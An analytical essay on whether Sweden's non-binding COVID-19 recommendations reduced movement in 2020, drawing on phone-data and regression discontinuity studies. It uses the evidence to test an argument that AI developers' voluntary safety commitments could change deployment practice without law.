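# Do recommendations without legal force change behaviour? Swedish COVID-19 mobility and AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

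## The Swedish rules and the argument drawn from them

In the spring of 2020 most European governments responded to COVID-19 with lockdowns, legal orders that closed schools, shops and workplaces or kept people at home. Sweden relied mostly on official advice, which people could ignore without risking a fine. Movement still fell sharply, which makes Sweden a useful case for asking whether a rule needs a penalty to change what people do. The same question applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), several of which have publicly promised to test their models and add safeguards before release, though no law required them to make that promise.

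In March 2020, the Swedish authorities advised people to work from home if they could, but an office worker in Stockholm who still took the train to work would not be fined. An AI company that has promised to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it might also face no fine for releasing it early. If the advice keeps the worker at home, is that a reason to expect the company to finish its tests when a competitor's launch is a week away?

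### What was in force on 26 March 2020

*Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Population Mobility under Mild Policies* (Dahlberg, Edin and colleagues, 2020) estimates from mobile phone records that people around Stockholm travelled 38 per cent less far from home that Thursday than they otherwise would have. By then Denmark had banned gatherings of more than ten people, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom were in lockdown. The following measures applied in Sweden.

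| From | Measure | Who had to act | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | No public gatherings or events above 500 participants | Organisers | Binding: fine or up to six months in prison |
| 13 March | Stay at home with cold or flu-like symptoms | Everyone | Advice |
| 16 March | Limit contact with other people | People over 70 | Advice |
| 16 March | Consider recommending home working | Employers | Advice |
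| 17 March | Switch to distance teaching | Upper secondary schools, adult education, universities | Advice |
| 19 March | Avoid non-essential travel within Sweden | Everyone | Advice |
| 19 March | No non-essential entry from outside the European Economic Area | Foreign citizens, with exceptions | Binding |
| 25 March | Seated service or takeaway only, no crowding or long queues | Restaurants, bars, cafés | Binding: possible closure |

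So Sweden had already had mandates for two weeks by the day in question. The limit on gatherings began as advice from the Public Health Agency, the national authority for disease control, and the Government made it a ban the same day, 11 March. It covered demonstrations, religious services, theatre, concerts and sport, indoors and outdoors, and police could break up an event that exceeded it, according to the Swedish Ministry of Justice's *Ordinance on a prohibition against holding public gatherings and events* (2020). The entry ban followed a call from the European Union for travel restrictions, and Sweden Abroad's *Update regarding Covid-19 respons in Sweden* (2020) gives the ban's first term as 30 days.

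The restaurant rules were clearly binding, although the Coronavirus Commission (2021), the official inquiry into Sweden's handling of the pandemic, left them out of its list of the mandatory regulations of March 2020. The Public Health Agency's text (Folkhälsomyndigheten, 2020) required every business covered by the rules to prevent crowding. It also gave the regional infectious disease doctor the power to prohibit any business that did not comply, after consulting the municipality.

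All of these mandates applied to organisers, businesses or foreign travellers, and none required Stockholm residents to stay at home. They could still reduce movement, since people have fewer reasons to go out when there are no concerts to attend and they can't stand in bars. Any estimate of the advice's effect has to allow for that.

The advice was mild and sometimes tentative. The agency addressed its message on home working to employers, who "may consider recommending that" staff work from home, according to *Persons over the age of 70 should limit their social contacts*, a notice on the authorities' emergency information website, Krisinformation.se. Another Krisinformation.se notice, *Public Health Agency of Sweden*, asked people to consider whether weekend trips and other journeys were necessary. The agency also wanted people without symptoms to go on with their usual daily activities,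 even if someone in the family had the virus.

Some of the advice left individuals less choice than the word "advice" suggests. Krisinformation.se's *The Public Health Agency of Sweden recommends remote learning* shows that the request for distance teaching was addressed to institutions. Once a university agreed, its students had no lectures to travel to. The Government also temporarily relaxed the rules on sick pay, so staying at home with a mild cough cost people less than usual. Neither measure was a mandate, but both did more than persuade individuals.

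### The legal standing of general advice

Swedish law has a formal category for official advice called *allmänna råd* ("general advice" or "general recommendations"). The legal scholar Wenander (2021), in *Sweden*, takes the definition from the ordinance on official gazettes, which says that general advice concerns how to apply a statute and sets out how someone "may or ought to act". An agency needs power delegated by parliament to issue a binding regulation, but not to issue general advice. However, general advice cannot create any duty that legislation does not already contain.

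During the pandemic, the underlying duty came from the Communicable Diseases Act of 2004, which requires everyone to help prevent transmission by taking reasonable precautions. The Act does not specify what is reasonable in a given month, so the advice did that. Under the first section of a later version of the agency's rules, amended up to December 2020, "you are obliged" (*du är skyldig*) to take precautions against spreading the virus (Folkhälsomyndigheten, 2020). The general advice beneath it lists things you "ought" (*bör*) to do, such as staying at home with symptoms or agreeing with your employer to work from home where possible.

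A person who ignored the list therefore broke no rule in it, but might have been failing in the duty it explained. The difference rarely mattered in practice. According to The Local's *What happens if you break Sweden's coronavirus restrictions?*, someone who infected others knowingly or through negligence could be prosecuted, while someone who took the bus or stood too close to others was unlikely to face any legal consequence.

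Bitte Bråstad, the agency's chief lawyer, described general advice as "in between regulations and recommendations" in an October 2020 interview. The Local's *New coronavirus measures rolled out in three Swedish regions* quotes the remark. Bråstad was talking about local advice during the second wave, and also called it a "strong recommendation". This seems right as a description of what officials expected of people, but it is doubtful as law, because a Swedish norm is either binding or not, and Wenander is clear that general advice is not binding.

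The public had reason to think that general advice was binding. The agency's Director-General was quoted as saying that it was, and journalists and officials often spoke of "prohibitions". In 2007 a government inquiry had proposed abolishing general advice as a category because it blurred the line between binding and non-binding rules, but the proposal was not adopted. If some people stayed at home because they believed the law required it, their behaviour is much weaker evidence about the effect of advice than about the effect of a perceived legal duty.

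The fall in movement on 26 March came before the formal instrument that people most often credit for it, the general advice addressed to everyone. Krisinformation.se's *Public Health Agency of Sweden* (2020) announced that advice as "new" on 1 April. By 26 March, the Stockholm worker had press notices and briefings to go on, which fall into a residual category of guidance (*rekommendationer*) with fewer formal requirements. Wenander notes that the boundary between the two categories is not always clear, and it probably mattered to few commuters.

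Sweden used advice partly because the Government had few other options. Winblad, Swenning and Spangler (2021) write in *Soft law and individual responsibility* that the constitution did not allow the restrictions on movement that a lockdown needs, and that Sweden cannot declare a state of emergency in peacetime. Wenander writes, a little more narrowly and probably more exactly, that parliament can limit freedom of movement by passing an Act, but that no Act in force when the virus arrived gave the Government power to order a general lockdown.

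The other reason is who was in charge. Swedish agencies are separate from the ministries and act in their own name, and ministers may not direct them in individual cases that involve the exercise of public power. That protection does not cover general advice, so the Government could have steered the agency informally, but it mostly deferred. The Coronavirus Commission (2022) later criticised ministers for depending too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which one person, the Director-General, was ultimately responsible. But this arrangement also meant that the advice came from epidemiologists rather than politicians, in a country where, as Dahlberg and colleagues point out, trust in public authorities is high. The Swedish case alone cannot show whether people would have listened as readily to a less trusted adviser.

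### Six terms

A *recommendation* is official advice that carries no penalty for those who ignore it, such as general advice or the request to think twice about a weekend trip. A *mandate* is a rule that people can be legally penalised for breaking. On 26 March, for example, putting on a concert for 600 people broke a mandate, whereas taking an unnecessary trip only meant ignoring a recommendation.

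*Soft law* means written norms meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Much official advice is soft law, but not all. On 13 May 2020 the Prime Minister told a press briefing that avoiding unnecessary travel now meant staying within two hours of home by car. Wenander could find no document setting this limit, so it was a recommendation but not soft law. Some soft law is not official advice, such as a code of conduct that a trade association writes for its members.

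A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to act in a stated way, that the law did not require it to make. It differs from a recommendation in who chooses the content. An agency makes a recommendation when it urges shops to limit the number of customers inside, but a shop that announces a limit of its own accord makes a commitment and picks the number itself.

*Compliance* is conduct that matches what was recommended or promised, whatever caused it. The *additional effect* is the part of a change that would not have happened without the recommendation or commitment. Suppose 60 of 100 office workers would have stayed at home anyway, out of fear or because their colleagues were doing so, and 70 stay at home after the agency advises it. Compliance is then 70 in 100 and the additional effect is 10 in 100. Similarly, if ten developers promise to test their models and all ten do so,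 compliance is 10 in 10, but if nine would have run the tests anyway, the promises changed the conduct of only one.

Most overclaiming comes from confusing these last two terms. In a survey by the Public Health Agency, over 80 per cent of people reported changing their behaviour during the pandemic, and about 87 per cent said they kept their distance from others. These figures measure compliance at best, and Wenander expressly declines to treat them as a clear effect of the recommendations. Vague wording makes even compliance hard to judge. The Coronavirus Commission complained that the authorities had asked restaurant guests to keep "a sensible distance" when they could have said two metres. Compliance with a company's promise to test "appropriately" would be hard to judge for the same reason.

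### The argument

The studies of Sweden during the pandemic do not draw lessons for AI companies. The argument below is a reconstruction of how one might draw them, with its premises listed so that each can be checked separately against the evidence.

1. In March 2020 people in Sweden changed their behaviour a great deal.
2. The recommendations caused a substantial part of that change.
3. AI developers' voluntary commitments resemble the recommendations in form.
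4. AI developers have the motives that made Swedes respond.

Conclusion: voluntary commitments can change deployment practice without law.

*Deployment practice* here covers what a developer releases, to whom, when, after which tests and with which safeguards.

The first premise is a matter of measurement and is the least controversial, but it supports the conclusion only together with the second, which is about additional effect. If frightened people would have stayed at home whatever the agency said, a large fall in movement is evidence of fear, not of the recommendations' effect. The Coronavirus Commission reports that movement dropped before the agency called for home working and less travel, which is a reason for caution. The binding rules, the sick pay and the closed lecture halls could also explain the fall. The recommendations may still have had an effect, but their share of the change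 needs to be estimated separately.

Swedish advice and AI developers' commitments are partly alike in form, since neither the advice nor the typical commitment is backed by a fine. But the advice came from a public authority addressing other people, while a commitment comes from the company whose conduct it is meant to restrain. The general advice of April also explained a legal duty, and a commitment may have no such duty behind it. Swedes also faced the prospect of harsher measures. The Prime Minister indicated that spring that the Government would take further decisions if people showed too little respect for the advice, and in April parliament gave it temporary powers to close shopping centres, restaurants and transport hubs. The Government never used these powers, and they lapsed on 30 June. Advice from a government that may soon legislate differs somewhat from advice without that prospect,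 so how closely commitments resemble the Swedish advice depends partly on whether AI developers expect legislation if they break their word.

The premise about motives looks the weakest. The office worker who stays at home protects other passengers but also avoids catching the virus on the train. A developer that delays a release bears the commercial loss itself, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Developers do have their own reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the beliefs of their staff. But those reasons are unlikely to be exactly as strong as a personal fear of infection, and the argument works only if they outweigh commercial pressure at least some of the time.

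The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "can change" would be true if one developer had once postponed one model because of a commitment. Anyone deciding whether to rely on commitments instead of legislation also needs to know how often they change a decision, and whether they still do so when keeping them is expensive.

Even a reliable effect might be too small. Dahlberg and colleagues were impressed by how much people had changed their habits, but left open whether the change was enough to slow the disease. The Coronavirus Commission judged that relying on voluntary advice had been "fundamentally correct", but also that Sweden's measures had been too few and too late, and that it should have closed a range of indoor venues in mid-March. These judgments are compatible, because advice can change behaviour without changing it enough. Similarly, a promise might lead an AI company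 to spend two extra weeks on tests, and the company might still release a model whose safeguards fail in the first month.

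## What the mobile phone data show

The argument's first premise is that people in Sweden changed their behaviour a great deal in March 2020. Mobile phone records support this for movement in and around Stockholm. They also show that movement changed less in Sweden than in neighbouring countries that spring, and that it had partly returned to normal by October before falling again in the second winter. The records contain positions and times but not people's reasons for moving or staying home, so they are much better evidence for the first premise than for the second.

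### Four Thursdays in Stockholm

Dahlberg and colleagues used records from one of Sweden's major mobile operators, which give the location of every phone on its network every five minutes. The study area, greater Stockholm including the university town of Uppsala, has about 2.6 million residents, and the records covered more than half a million phones. The researchers could follow each phone for at most 24 hours, so they compared the whole population on different days rather than the same individuals over time.

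They chose four Thursdays, because Thursday is the most typical weekday: 17 January and 28 March 2019, and 16 January and 26 March 2020. In mid-January 2020 Sweden had no confirmed cases, and Swedes had not yet begun to search for the virus online. By 26 March the country had 2,840 confirmed cases and 77 deaths.

The obvious approach is to subtract January 2020 from March 2020. But Stockholm in late March is lighter and warmer than in mid-January, and people would have moved differently even without a pandemic. The researchers therefore used *difference-in-differences*, a method that subtracts the change seen in a comparison period or group from the change under study:

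Effect = (March 2020 − January 2020) − (March 2019 − January 2019)

The second bracket represents the usual change from January to March. If people normally travel 300 metres further in March than in January, but in 2020 they travelled 2,000 metres less in March, the effect is a fall of 2,300 metres. Lasting differences between the two years, such as those caused by city growth, cancel out as long as they affect January and March equally.

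The method assumes that, without the pandemic, movement would have changed between January and March 2020 by as much as it did in 2019. Nobody can check this directly, because there was no March 2020 without the virus. The assumption would fail if one of the four days was unusual. For example, if 28 March 2019 was unusually sunny and drew people out of town, the ordinary spring increase would look too big, and so would the estimated fall in 2020. Having half a million phones doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in Stockholm gets the same weather, but more dates would have helped. Still, one unusual day seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of so large a fall.

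### How large the fall was

The main measure is the furthest each phone got from home during the day. On 16 January 2020 the average was 6,172 metres. The difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 2,346 metres, or 38 per cent of that average, which is the figure people usually quote.

That percentage is relative to the January distance, but people would probably have travelled farther on a normal 26 March. Shuttleworth, Toger and colleagues (2023), in *Did Liberal Lockdown Policies Change Spatial Behaviour in Sweden?*, followed phones in the same database over a longer period and measured the radius of gyration, roughly how far a phone's positions during a day spread out from their average position. A commuter whose phone spends equal time at home and at an office 10 kilometres away has a radius of 5 kilometres. In March 2019 the radius was 282 metres larger than in January 2019. So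 the fall in March 2020 was probably a little under 38 per cent of what people would otherwise have travelled.

The spring increase also makes a simple before-and-after comparison understate the change. Shuttleworth and colleagues estimate that the radius shrank by 733 metres between January and March 2020. It would normally have grown by 282 metres, so the estimated fall relative to normal is 1,015 metres.

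One of the best-known figures from Dahlberg and colleagues is a before-and-after comparison with no correction for 2019. The share of phones that stayed within a kilometre of home rose from 0.36 in January 2020 to 0.49 in March. They describe this as a 36 per cent increase, which is correct as a relative change and amounts to 13 more phones in every 100. About half of all phones still went further than a kilometre from home on 26 March.

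The share that went between 5 and 10 kilometres fell from 0.15 to 0.10, and the share that went 10 kilometres or more fell from 0.20 to 0.13. Dahlberg and colleagues conclude that the average fell mainly because more people hardly moved. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same pattern over the following year, with one large group staying close to home and a minority keeping nearer to its old habits. People in Sweden therefore changed their behaviour on average, but many changed little.

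The distance figures cover only the 54 per cent of phones, about 280,000, for which the researchers could infer a home location from where the phone was between 3:00 and 6:55 a.m. This method makes some errors, since a nurse on the night shift would seem to live at the hospital. Such errors matter little if they were as common in January as in March, but the excluded 46 per cent of phones may have belonged to people who responded differently.

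The study also found that daytime presence rose by 64 per cent in some residential areas and fell by 33 per cent in some commercial ones. These figures are easy to misread. The researchers divided the region into one-kilometre squares, counted the phones in each between 10 and 11 in the morning, and applied the same difference-in-differences calculation to every square. They then used a statistical test to find clusters of squares where the count had risen or fallen by more than chance would explain. The two figures are the average changes within those clusters.

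The averages are large partly because the test selected squares with large changes, so they do not describe the squares as a whole. The abstract says that the daytime population "in residential areas" rose by 64 per cent, which a reader could easily take to mean all residential areas.

Different daytime populations can also explain the gap between 64 and 33 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people stop travelling to a central district that normally holds 3,000 in the daytime. Presence there falls by a third. If the same people stay in suburbs that normally hold 1,560 in the daytime, presence there rises by 64 per cent. The maps do clearly show the direction of the change, out of central Stockholm, central Uppsala and the main commuter routes and into low-density suburbs. This is what one would expect if many office workers stayed at home.

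### Whether everyone responded alike

Dahlberg and colleagues also linked each phone's home square to population registers and found that the response differed little between neighbourhoods. The distance from home fell by 38.2 per cent in the tenth of areas with the most poverty, and by 37.5 per cent in the tenth with the most residents born in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The fall was 38.1 per cent in the tenth with the most people over 70 and 40.9 per cent in the tenth with the most graduates.

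The researchers found this "puzzling", because newspapers were reporting that staying at home was easier for the well-off, and 6 of the first 15 people to die in Stockholm belonged to the same minority group and lived in the same neighbourhood. One explanation they offer is that some groups changed their habits sooner than others. Data from a single date would miss this if the seriousness of the epidemic was already clear to everybody by 26 March. They also mention housing conditions, and leave the matter to later research.

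Later evidence suggests the puzzle was justified. Shuttleworth and colleagues estimate that the space people covered in a day shrank by almost half in areas with many graduates but stayed at about its normal level in areas with few. They found no such difference between areas with high and low minority shares. These are predictions from a linear model, so they may exaggerate the contrast at the extremes. But the national travel survey shows a similar pattern. *Resmönster under coronapandemin 2020–2021* (2022), a report by the government's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, found that work trips fell by 30 per cent in the top income quarter and changed much less among people who earned less.

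The results are less contradictory than they look. Dahlberg and colleagues compared the areas with the most graduates to the regional average, not to the areas with the fewest, so they could have missed a weak response in the least educated areas. That doesn't explain why poor areas responded as strongly as the rest, but some of them may have had many students, who have low incomes and whose lectures had just moved online.

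If the education gradient is real, the largest voluntary changes in behaviour seem to have come from people who gave up little by making them. An accountant can work from home, for example, but a bus driver who stays home loses the day's work. AI developers may have to give up much more to keep their promises.

### Virus and policy in one number

The most important limit of the 38 per cent figure is that it combines the effect of official advice with the effects of everything else that arrived with the pandemic, such as fear of infection and employers' own decisions. The comparison year, 2019, had neither the virus nor the advice, so comparing against it removes only the effect of the season.

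Dahlberg and colleagues state in their methods section that the estimate captures the combined impact of "virus spread and government actions". In the abstract, however, they conclude that "mild government policies can compel people to adopt social distancing behavior". The estimate can't support that conclusion, because it would have been the same whether fear or advice kept people at home.

The timing doesn't separate the two causes either. Travel fell abruptly from 11 March, according to Transport Analysis' *Changes in travel patterns in Sweden during the first six months* (2021). That day, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and the Swedish authorities announced the first limit on gatherings. Telia's *Coronavirus leads to sharp drop in travel in Sweden and Norway*, which uses data from the operator's own network, puts the first big Swedish change at 16 March. The agency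 raised home working with employers that day, but many large companies were already sending staff home that week.

Ågren, Bjelkmar and Allison (2021) recall in *The use of anonymized and aggregated telecom mobility data* that around the start of March several businesses, including Telia, had already told employees who had been in parts of northern Italy to stay away from the office. Phone data would not distinguish these employees, who were following their employer's instruction, from people following official advice.

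More detailed phone data would not separate the effect of advice from the effect of fear. Trafikanalys' *Mobilnätsdata som källa till Resvanor i Sverige* (2023) judged Telia's records more reliable than the national survey for counting trips, but noted that they lack the purpose of the trip, the means of transport and the traveller's age and sex. Even with those details, researchers would need to compare people who faced a similar threat from the virus but received different advice.

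### Stockholm beside Copenhagen and Oslo

A fall of 38 per cent is large compared with an ordinary spring, but this doesn't show how it compares with the response in countries that relied more on legal restrictions. Dahlberg and colleagues cite Google's figures for 29 March 2020, which come from phones whose owners had location history turned on. Telia published its own figures on trips in the Nordic capitals between 12 and 19 March.

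| Capital | Presence at transit stations (Google) | Presence in residential areas (Google) | Number of trips (Telia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | −45% | +7% | −28% |
| Copenhagen | −55% | +10% | −37% |
| Oslo | −64% | +14% | −42% |

Stockholm changed least on all three measures, but its fall in transit use was still about 80 per cent of Copenhagen's and 70 per cent of Oslo's. People there changed their behaviour substantially without a lockdown.

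The order of the three cities is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. Google's *COVID-19 Community Mobility Report* (2020) advises against using the data to compare countries, because location accuracy and the way Google categorises places vary between regions. Our World in Data's *Google Mobility Trends* explains that the baseline is the median for the same day of the week between 3 January and 6 February 2020, so the figures are not corrected for the season. In addition, 29 March was a Sunday, when few people commute in any of the three cities. Dahlberg and colleagues treat the comparison as anecdotal for reasons like these.

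Transit figures also overstate how much people stayed at home, because some travellers switched to other transport. Trafikanalys found that demand for Swedish public transport roughly halved during the pandemic, while the total number of trips fell by only 13 per cent. Cycling and driving each made up a larger share of trips. Telia's figures count trips by any means, so they avoid this problem, but they cover a week in which Norwegians and Danes had started to stay at home several days before Swedes did. Part of the gap in Telia's figures may therefore reflect Sweden's later start.

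The difference was greater for Sweden as a whole. According to Google data in *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland* (Yarmol-Matusiak, Cipriano and Stranges, 2021), visits to shops, restaurants and leisure venues fell by about 20 per cent in Sweden from late March to mid-April, and by 40 to 50 per cent in Norway, Denmark and Finland. Stockholm county was closer to these countries than the rest of Sweden was, which is a good reason not to apply the 38 per cent figure to the whole country.

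Other comparisons give similar results. *Public Mobility and Social Media Attention in Response to COVID-19* puts the largest weekly fall in such visits at 24 per cent in Sweden and 38 per cent in Denmark. *The unseen toll* compares Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", a statistical stand-in built from other countries. Between March and June 2020, Swedes spent much less time at work than before the pandemic, but the fall was substantially smaller than in the stand-in. *Svenskar stannade hemma under pandemin* (Brådvik, Augustsson and colleagues, 2024) found that from March to May 2020, movement in Sweden stayed at least as close to normal as in any other country in the European Economic Area.

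So the first premise holds, but whether Swedes changed their behaviour "a great deal" depends on the comparison. They changed it much more than in an ordinary spring but, at first, much less than people in comparable countries did.

### Whether the change lasted

The difference between Sweden and its neighbours shrank within weeks. Yarmol-Matusiak and colleagues report that by mid-May Swedes were staying at home about as much as other Nordic populations, and that they kept this up into early July while the others returned to normal. Ågren and colleagues also describe the Swedish response as sustained. They found that trips fell immediately by about 20 per cent, and that trips between counties in April to June 2020 were 39 per cent below the same months of 2019. Two of the three researchers worked for Telia and the third for the Public Health Agency, so they had some interest in a favourable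 account. Their data also end in the autumn of 2020.

Other reports from the same months suggest that the response was fading. In late April, The Local's *How travel increased in Sweden last week despite coronavirus warnings* (2020) reported that daily trips had been rising since the end of March. Ågren told journalists that fewer people in Stockholm seemed to be working from home than in mid-March, although the authorities had stepped up their appeals. The Local also reported that domestic journeys returned to their level in the week before the first guidelines during a heatwave that summer.

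The summer reports understate the fall in travel because they compare warm months with a winter or early spring baseline. Swedes normally travel more in July than in early March, so a return to the March level is still a reduction. The 40 most common trips in the country were down 21 per cent from July 2019, according to The Local's *Here's how travel habits changed in Sweden this July* (2020). Dahlberg and colleagues avoided this error by including 2019.

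The best evidence for the period into 2021 comes from Shuttleworth and colleagues, who tracked phones with a home within 50 kilometres of Stockholm's main station on selected dates. The first column of figures below gives their estimates of the radius of gyration relative to January 2019. Their table labels the reference date January 2020, apparently a misprint, since that month also has its own row. The last column subtracts the value for the same month of 2019 to remove the ordinary seasonal pattern.

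| Date | Change from January 2019 | Change from the same month of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | +134 m | +134 m |
| March 2020 | −599 m | −881 m |
| October 2020 | −104 m | −438 m |
| January 2021 | −656 m | −656 m |
| March 2021 | −643 m | −925 m |

A year after the first advice, Stockholmers were moving even less, allowing for the season, than in March 2020. But in October 2020, when the rules were looser, half of the reduction had disappeared. The reduction returned after a second wave of infections and after the authorities tightened the rules twice in November and again in December.

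Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that Swedish policy achieved a long-term reduction in mobility, and that "nudges" and appeals to responsibility appear to have worked. The first claim is fair if "long-term" allows for a smaller reduction in the middle of the period. The second has the same weakness as the abstract of Dahlberg and colleagues, because the model behind it doesn't separate the effect of policy from that of the virus either. Low mobility in early 2021 is also poor evidence that the advice of March 2020 was still working, because by then people faced a new wave and stricter rules, and many had a year's experience of working from home.

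By Easter 2021, people seem to have resumed some of their holiday travel, while their movement on ordinary Thursdays stayed as restricted as before. On the Thursday before Easter in 2019, the radius was 1,532 metres above the January level, as families left town. In 2020 it was 226 metres below that level. In 2021 it was 526 metres above, about a third of the 2019 increase.

The Local's *Here's how Christmas travel changed in Sweden in 2020* (2020) reports Telia's figures for that Christmas. Long journeys were down by 40 per cent on the year before, but journeys within municipalities were down by only 17 per cent, and the ski resorts were nearly as busy as usual. *Leisure mobility changes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Östh, Toger and colleagues, 2023) found that the summer shift towards nature and sparsely populated places was stronger in 2021 than in 2020.

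Trafikanalys reports that trips in the national survey fell by 13 per cent over the whole period from March 2020 to August 2021, which included quiet months. The much larger fall of 38 per cent is in distance travelled around the capital on one day near the height of the first wave, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Someone who stopped commuting 15 kilometres and walked to the local shop instead would have made as many trips as before over a much shorter distance.

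The longest series, Google's, runs to October 2022. From June 2021, Swedes moved less, relative to the start of 2020, than people in the rest of the European Economic Area. Brådvik and colleagues found that Swedes did not return to their earlier behaviour even after most adults had been vaccinated and Sweden had lifted nearly all its measures. The missing seasonal correction distorts this comparison too, because tourist countries such as Greece and Croatia get many more visitors every summer. If the Swedish reduction was real, though, by the end it was no longer compliance with official advice. The advice may have helped start the habit of working from home, but employees and employers then had their own reasons to keep it.

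## How much of the change the recommendations caused

The argument's second premise is that the recommendations caused a substantial part of the fall in movement in March 2020. Nobody has measured that part directly, because the whole country received the same general advice within a few days, leaving no group without it for comparison. However, one recommendation was specifically for people aged 70 and over, and it had a modest measured effect. Studies of Norway, Japan and the United States, where rules differed between places, help to show what else reduced movement.

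### Six possible causes

At least six things could have kept people in Stockholm at home on 26 March:

- News. Garz and Zhuang (2022), in *Media Coverage and Pandemic Behaviour*, counted about 191,000 articles on the virus in Swedish newspapers between 16 March and the end of 2020.
- Fear of infection. Sweden had its first COVID-19 death on 11 March.
- The example of others. Someone whose colleagues have all gone home has less reason to go in.
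- Employers' decisions to send staff home.
- The few mandates.
- The advice itself.

These causes overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100 per cent. If a manager closes an office because of the Public Health Agency's notice, both the notice and the manager's decision caused the staff to stay at home, and the change still counts towards the additional effect of the advice.

### People just under and just over 70

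On 16 March 2020, the agency advised everyone aged 70 or over to avoid crowded places and contact with people outside their household. A healthy 69-year-old received only the general advice. Bonander, Stranges and colleagues (2022) used this age cutoff to estimate the effect of the extra recommendation in *A regression discontinuity analysis of the social distancing recommendations for older adults*.

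*Regression discontinuity* is a method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off at which a policy starts to apply. Comparing all Swedes over 70 with all younger ones would be misleading, because older people are frailer, more often retired and probably more afraid of the virus. But these differences build up gradually, and a 70-year-old is hardly frailer than a 69-year-old. If visits to crowded places decline smoothly with age and then drop abruptly at 70, ageing can't explain the drop, but the recommendation can. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

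Visits = α + τ × D + f(age)

Here D is 1 for people aged 70 or over and 0 for everyone else. The term f(age) is the smooth relationship between age and visits, α is a constant, and τ is the jump in visits at age 70, which is the effect of the recommendation.

Between 7 May and 31 July 2020, about 96,000 users of a symptom-tracking app, aged 39 to 79, reported how often in the past week they had been somewhere with lots of people, such as a grocery shop, public transport or work. The researchers fitted a straight line on each side of the cut-off at age 70 and estimated that people just over 70 made 0.47 fewer such visits a week than people just under 70, or about one fewer per fortnight, a fall of 13 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.89 to −0.05, so the data are compatible with a reduction anywhere from one visit every 20 weeks to nearly one visit a week.

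The result also depends on the shape of f(age). With a quadratic curve instead of a straight line, the estimated drop is larger, at 0.57 visits, but the interval for the change runs from −1.25 to 0.11, which includes zero. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is very uncertain.

If a fall of 0.47 visits is 13 per cent, people just under 70 were making about 3.6 visits a week to crowded places, compared with an average of 5.4 for all participants. So a typical 70-year-old went to crowded places much less than a typical participant, and most of that gap had nothing to do with the recommendation for over-70s. Retirement probably explains some of it, and greater fear of the virus may explain some more.

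The jump at 70 measures the recommendation's effect only if nothing else that affects visits changes abruptly at that age. Bonander and colleagues know of no other relevant Swedish policy with the same cut-off, and most Swedes retire at around 65. As a check, they also looked at outdoor trips with little social contact, which the recommendation allowed. The estimated change at the cut-off was −0.50 trips a week, with an interval from −1.22 to 0.21, which the researchers count as no evidence of an effect. That is fair, since the fall is only 5 per cent, but in absolute terms it is as large as the fall in visits to crowded places, so the check is only partly reassuring.

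The app's users were volunteers, and they were healthier and less likely to live in disadvantaged areas than other Swedes. If better-off people follow advice more readily, 13 per cent is too high for the country as a whole. Users also reported their own behaviour. A 71-year-old who knows that the agency wants over-70s to stay out of supermarkets may be reluctant to admit going to one, which would produce a jump at exactly 70 even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

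Hospital and death records have neither of these problems. The researchers had records for all 5.4 million people in Sweden aged 39 or over, of whom 21,804 went to hospital with COVID-19 or died of it during the first wave. Severe cases were 16 per cent rarer just above the cut-off than they would have been without the recommendation (a ratio of 0.84, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.00, where 1.00 means no effect). The quadratic version gives a ratio of 0.78, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.99. Neither result is conclusive, but the effect is more credible because it appears in the same direction in two datasets with different weaknesses.

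Bonander and colleagues calculate that the recommendation prevented about 1,800 severe cases, including about 620 deaths. The interval for severe cases runs from 19 to 3,636. The calculation also assumes that the recommendation reduced risk by the same proportion for 90-year-olds as for 70-year-olds, which the method can't show. The Public Health Agency's simulation gave a slightly higher range for hospital admissions prevented, 2,100 to 3,600, but the agency assumed how much people reduced their contacts.

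The results for Stockholm are the hardest to interpret. Visits to crowded places seem to have fallen by 0.83 a week there, more than elsewhere, but severe cases among people just over 70 were 8 per cent higher than expected, compared with 24 per cent lower in the rest of Sweden. Both Stockholm estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the researchers call them inconclusive. This uncertainty matters because the best evidence on movement in March comes from the Stockholm region.

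Other features of the study probably make the effect look smaller than it was. The researchers knew only people's year of birth and counted those born in 1949 or earlier as over 70, so someone who turned 70 in February 2020 was counted as under 70. Some people just under 70 lived with an older partner and may have stayed away from crowds for the partner's sake. Others had diabetes, heart disease or another condition for which the agency gave the same advice at any age.

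### What the 13 per cent leaves out

The effect at 70 is the additional effect of the age recommendation, beyond that of the general advice to avoid unnecessary journeys and stay at home with symptoms. People of 69 had received the general advice too, so comparing them with 70-year-olds doesn't show how much it changed behaviour. The general advice could have had a smaller effect than the age recommendation, because it was vaguer and addressed to people at less risk, or a larger one, because 70-year-olds had already given up the easiest outings to forgo by the time the agency's extra request reached them.

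The 13 per cent figure measures how often 70-year-olds visited crowded places between May and July, compared with slightly younger people. Dahlberg and colleagues estimated a 38 per cent fall in how far phone users of all ages travelled from home on one Thursday in March, compared with normal. It is therefore wrong to subtract the 13 per cent from the 38 per cent and attribute the remaining 25 points to fear.

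The measured change in travel can depend heavily on the type of travel counted, even for the same people and the same advice. By November 2020, air traffic in Sweden had fallen by around 80 per cent, but car traffic on national highways had fallen by only around 15 per cent, according to *Who continued travelling by public transport during COVID-19?*.

The jump at 70 also combines two effects of the recommendation. The authorities asked people to avoid crowds, and in doing so they revealed that they considered 70-year-olds to be in danger. Some people may have stayed away because they were asked to, while others who had felt safe may have stayed away because the warning frightened them, which is a different response from complying with a request.

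Finland had a similar recommendation for people over 70 from 16 March to 23 June 2020, but its wording was stricter and resembled quarantine. *The effect of age-specific stay-at-home recommendation on healthcare utilization* (Laaksonen, Kortelainen and Salokangas, 2026) applied the same method to records for the whole population. People just over the cut-off made fewer visits to dentists, physiotherapists and non-urgent specialists, but were no less likely to use emergency departments or stay in hospital. The researchers had no data on individuals' movements, so they could not tell how closely people followed the recommendation. Still, this is a second case in which advice with an age limit changed behaviour at that age, mainly by reducing healthcare visits that could wait.

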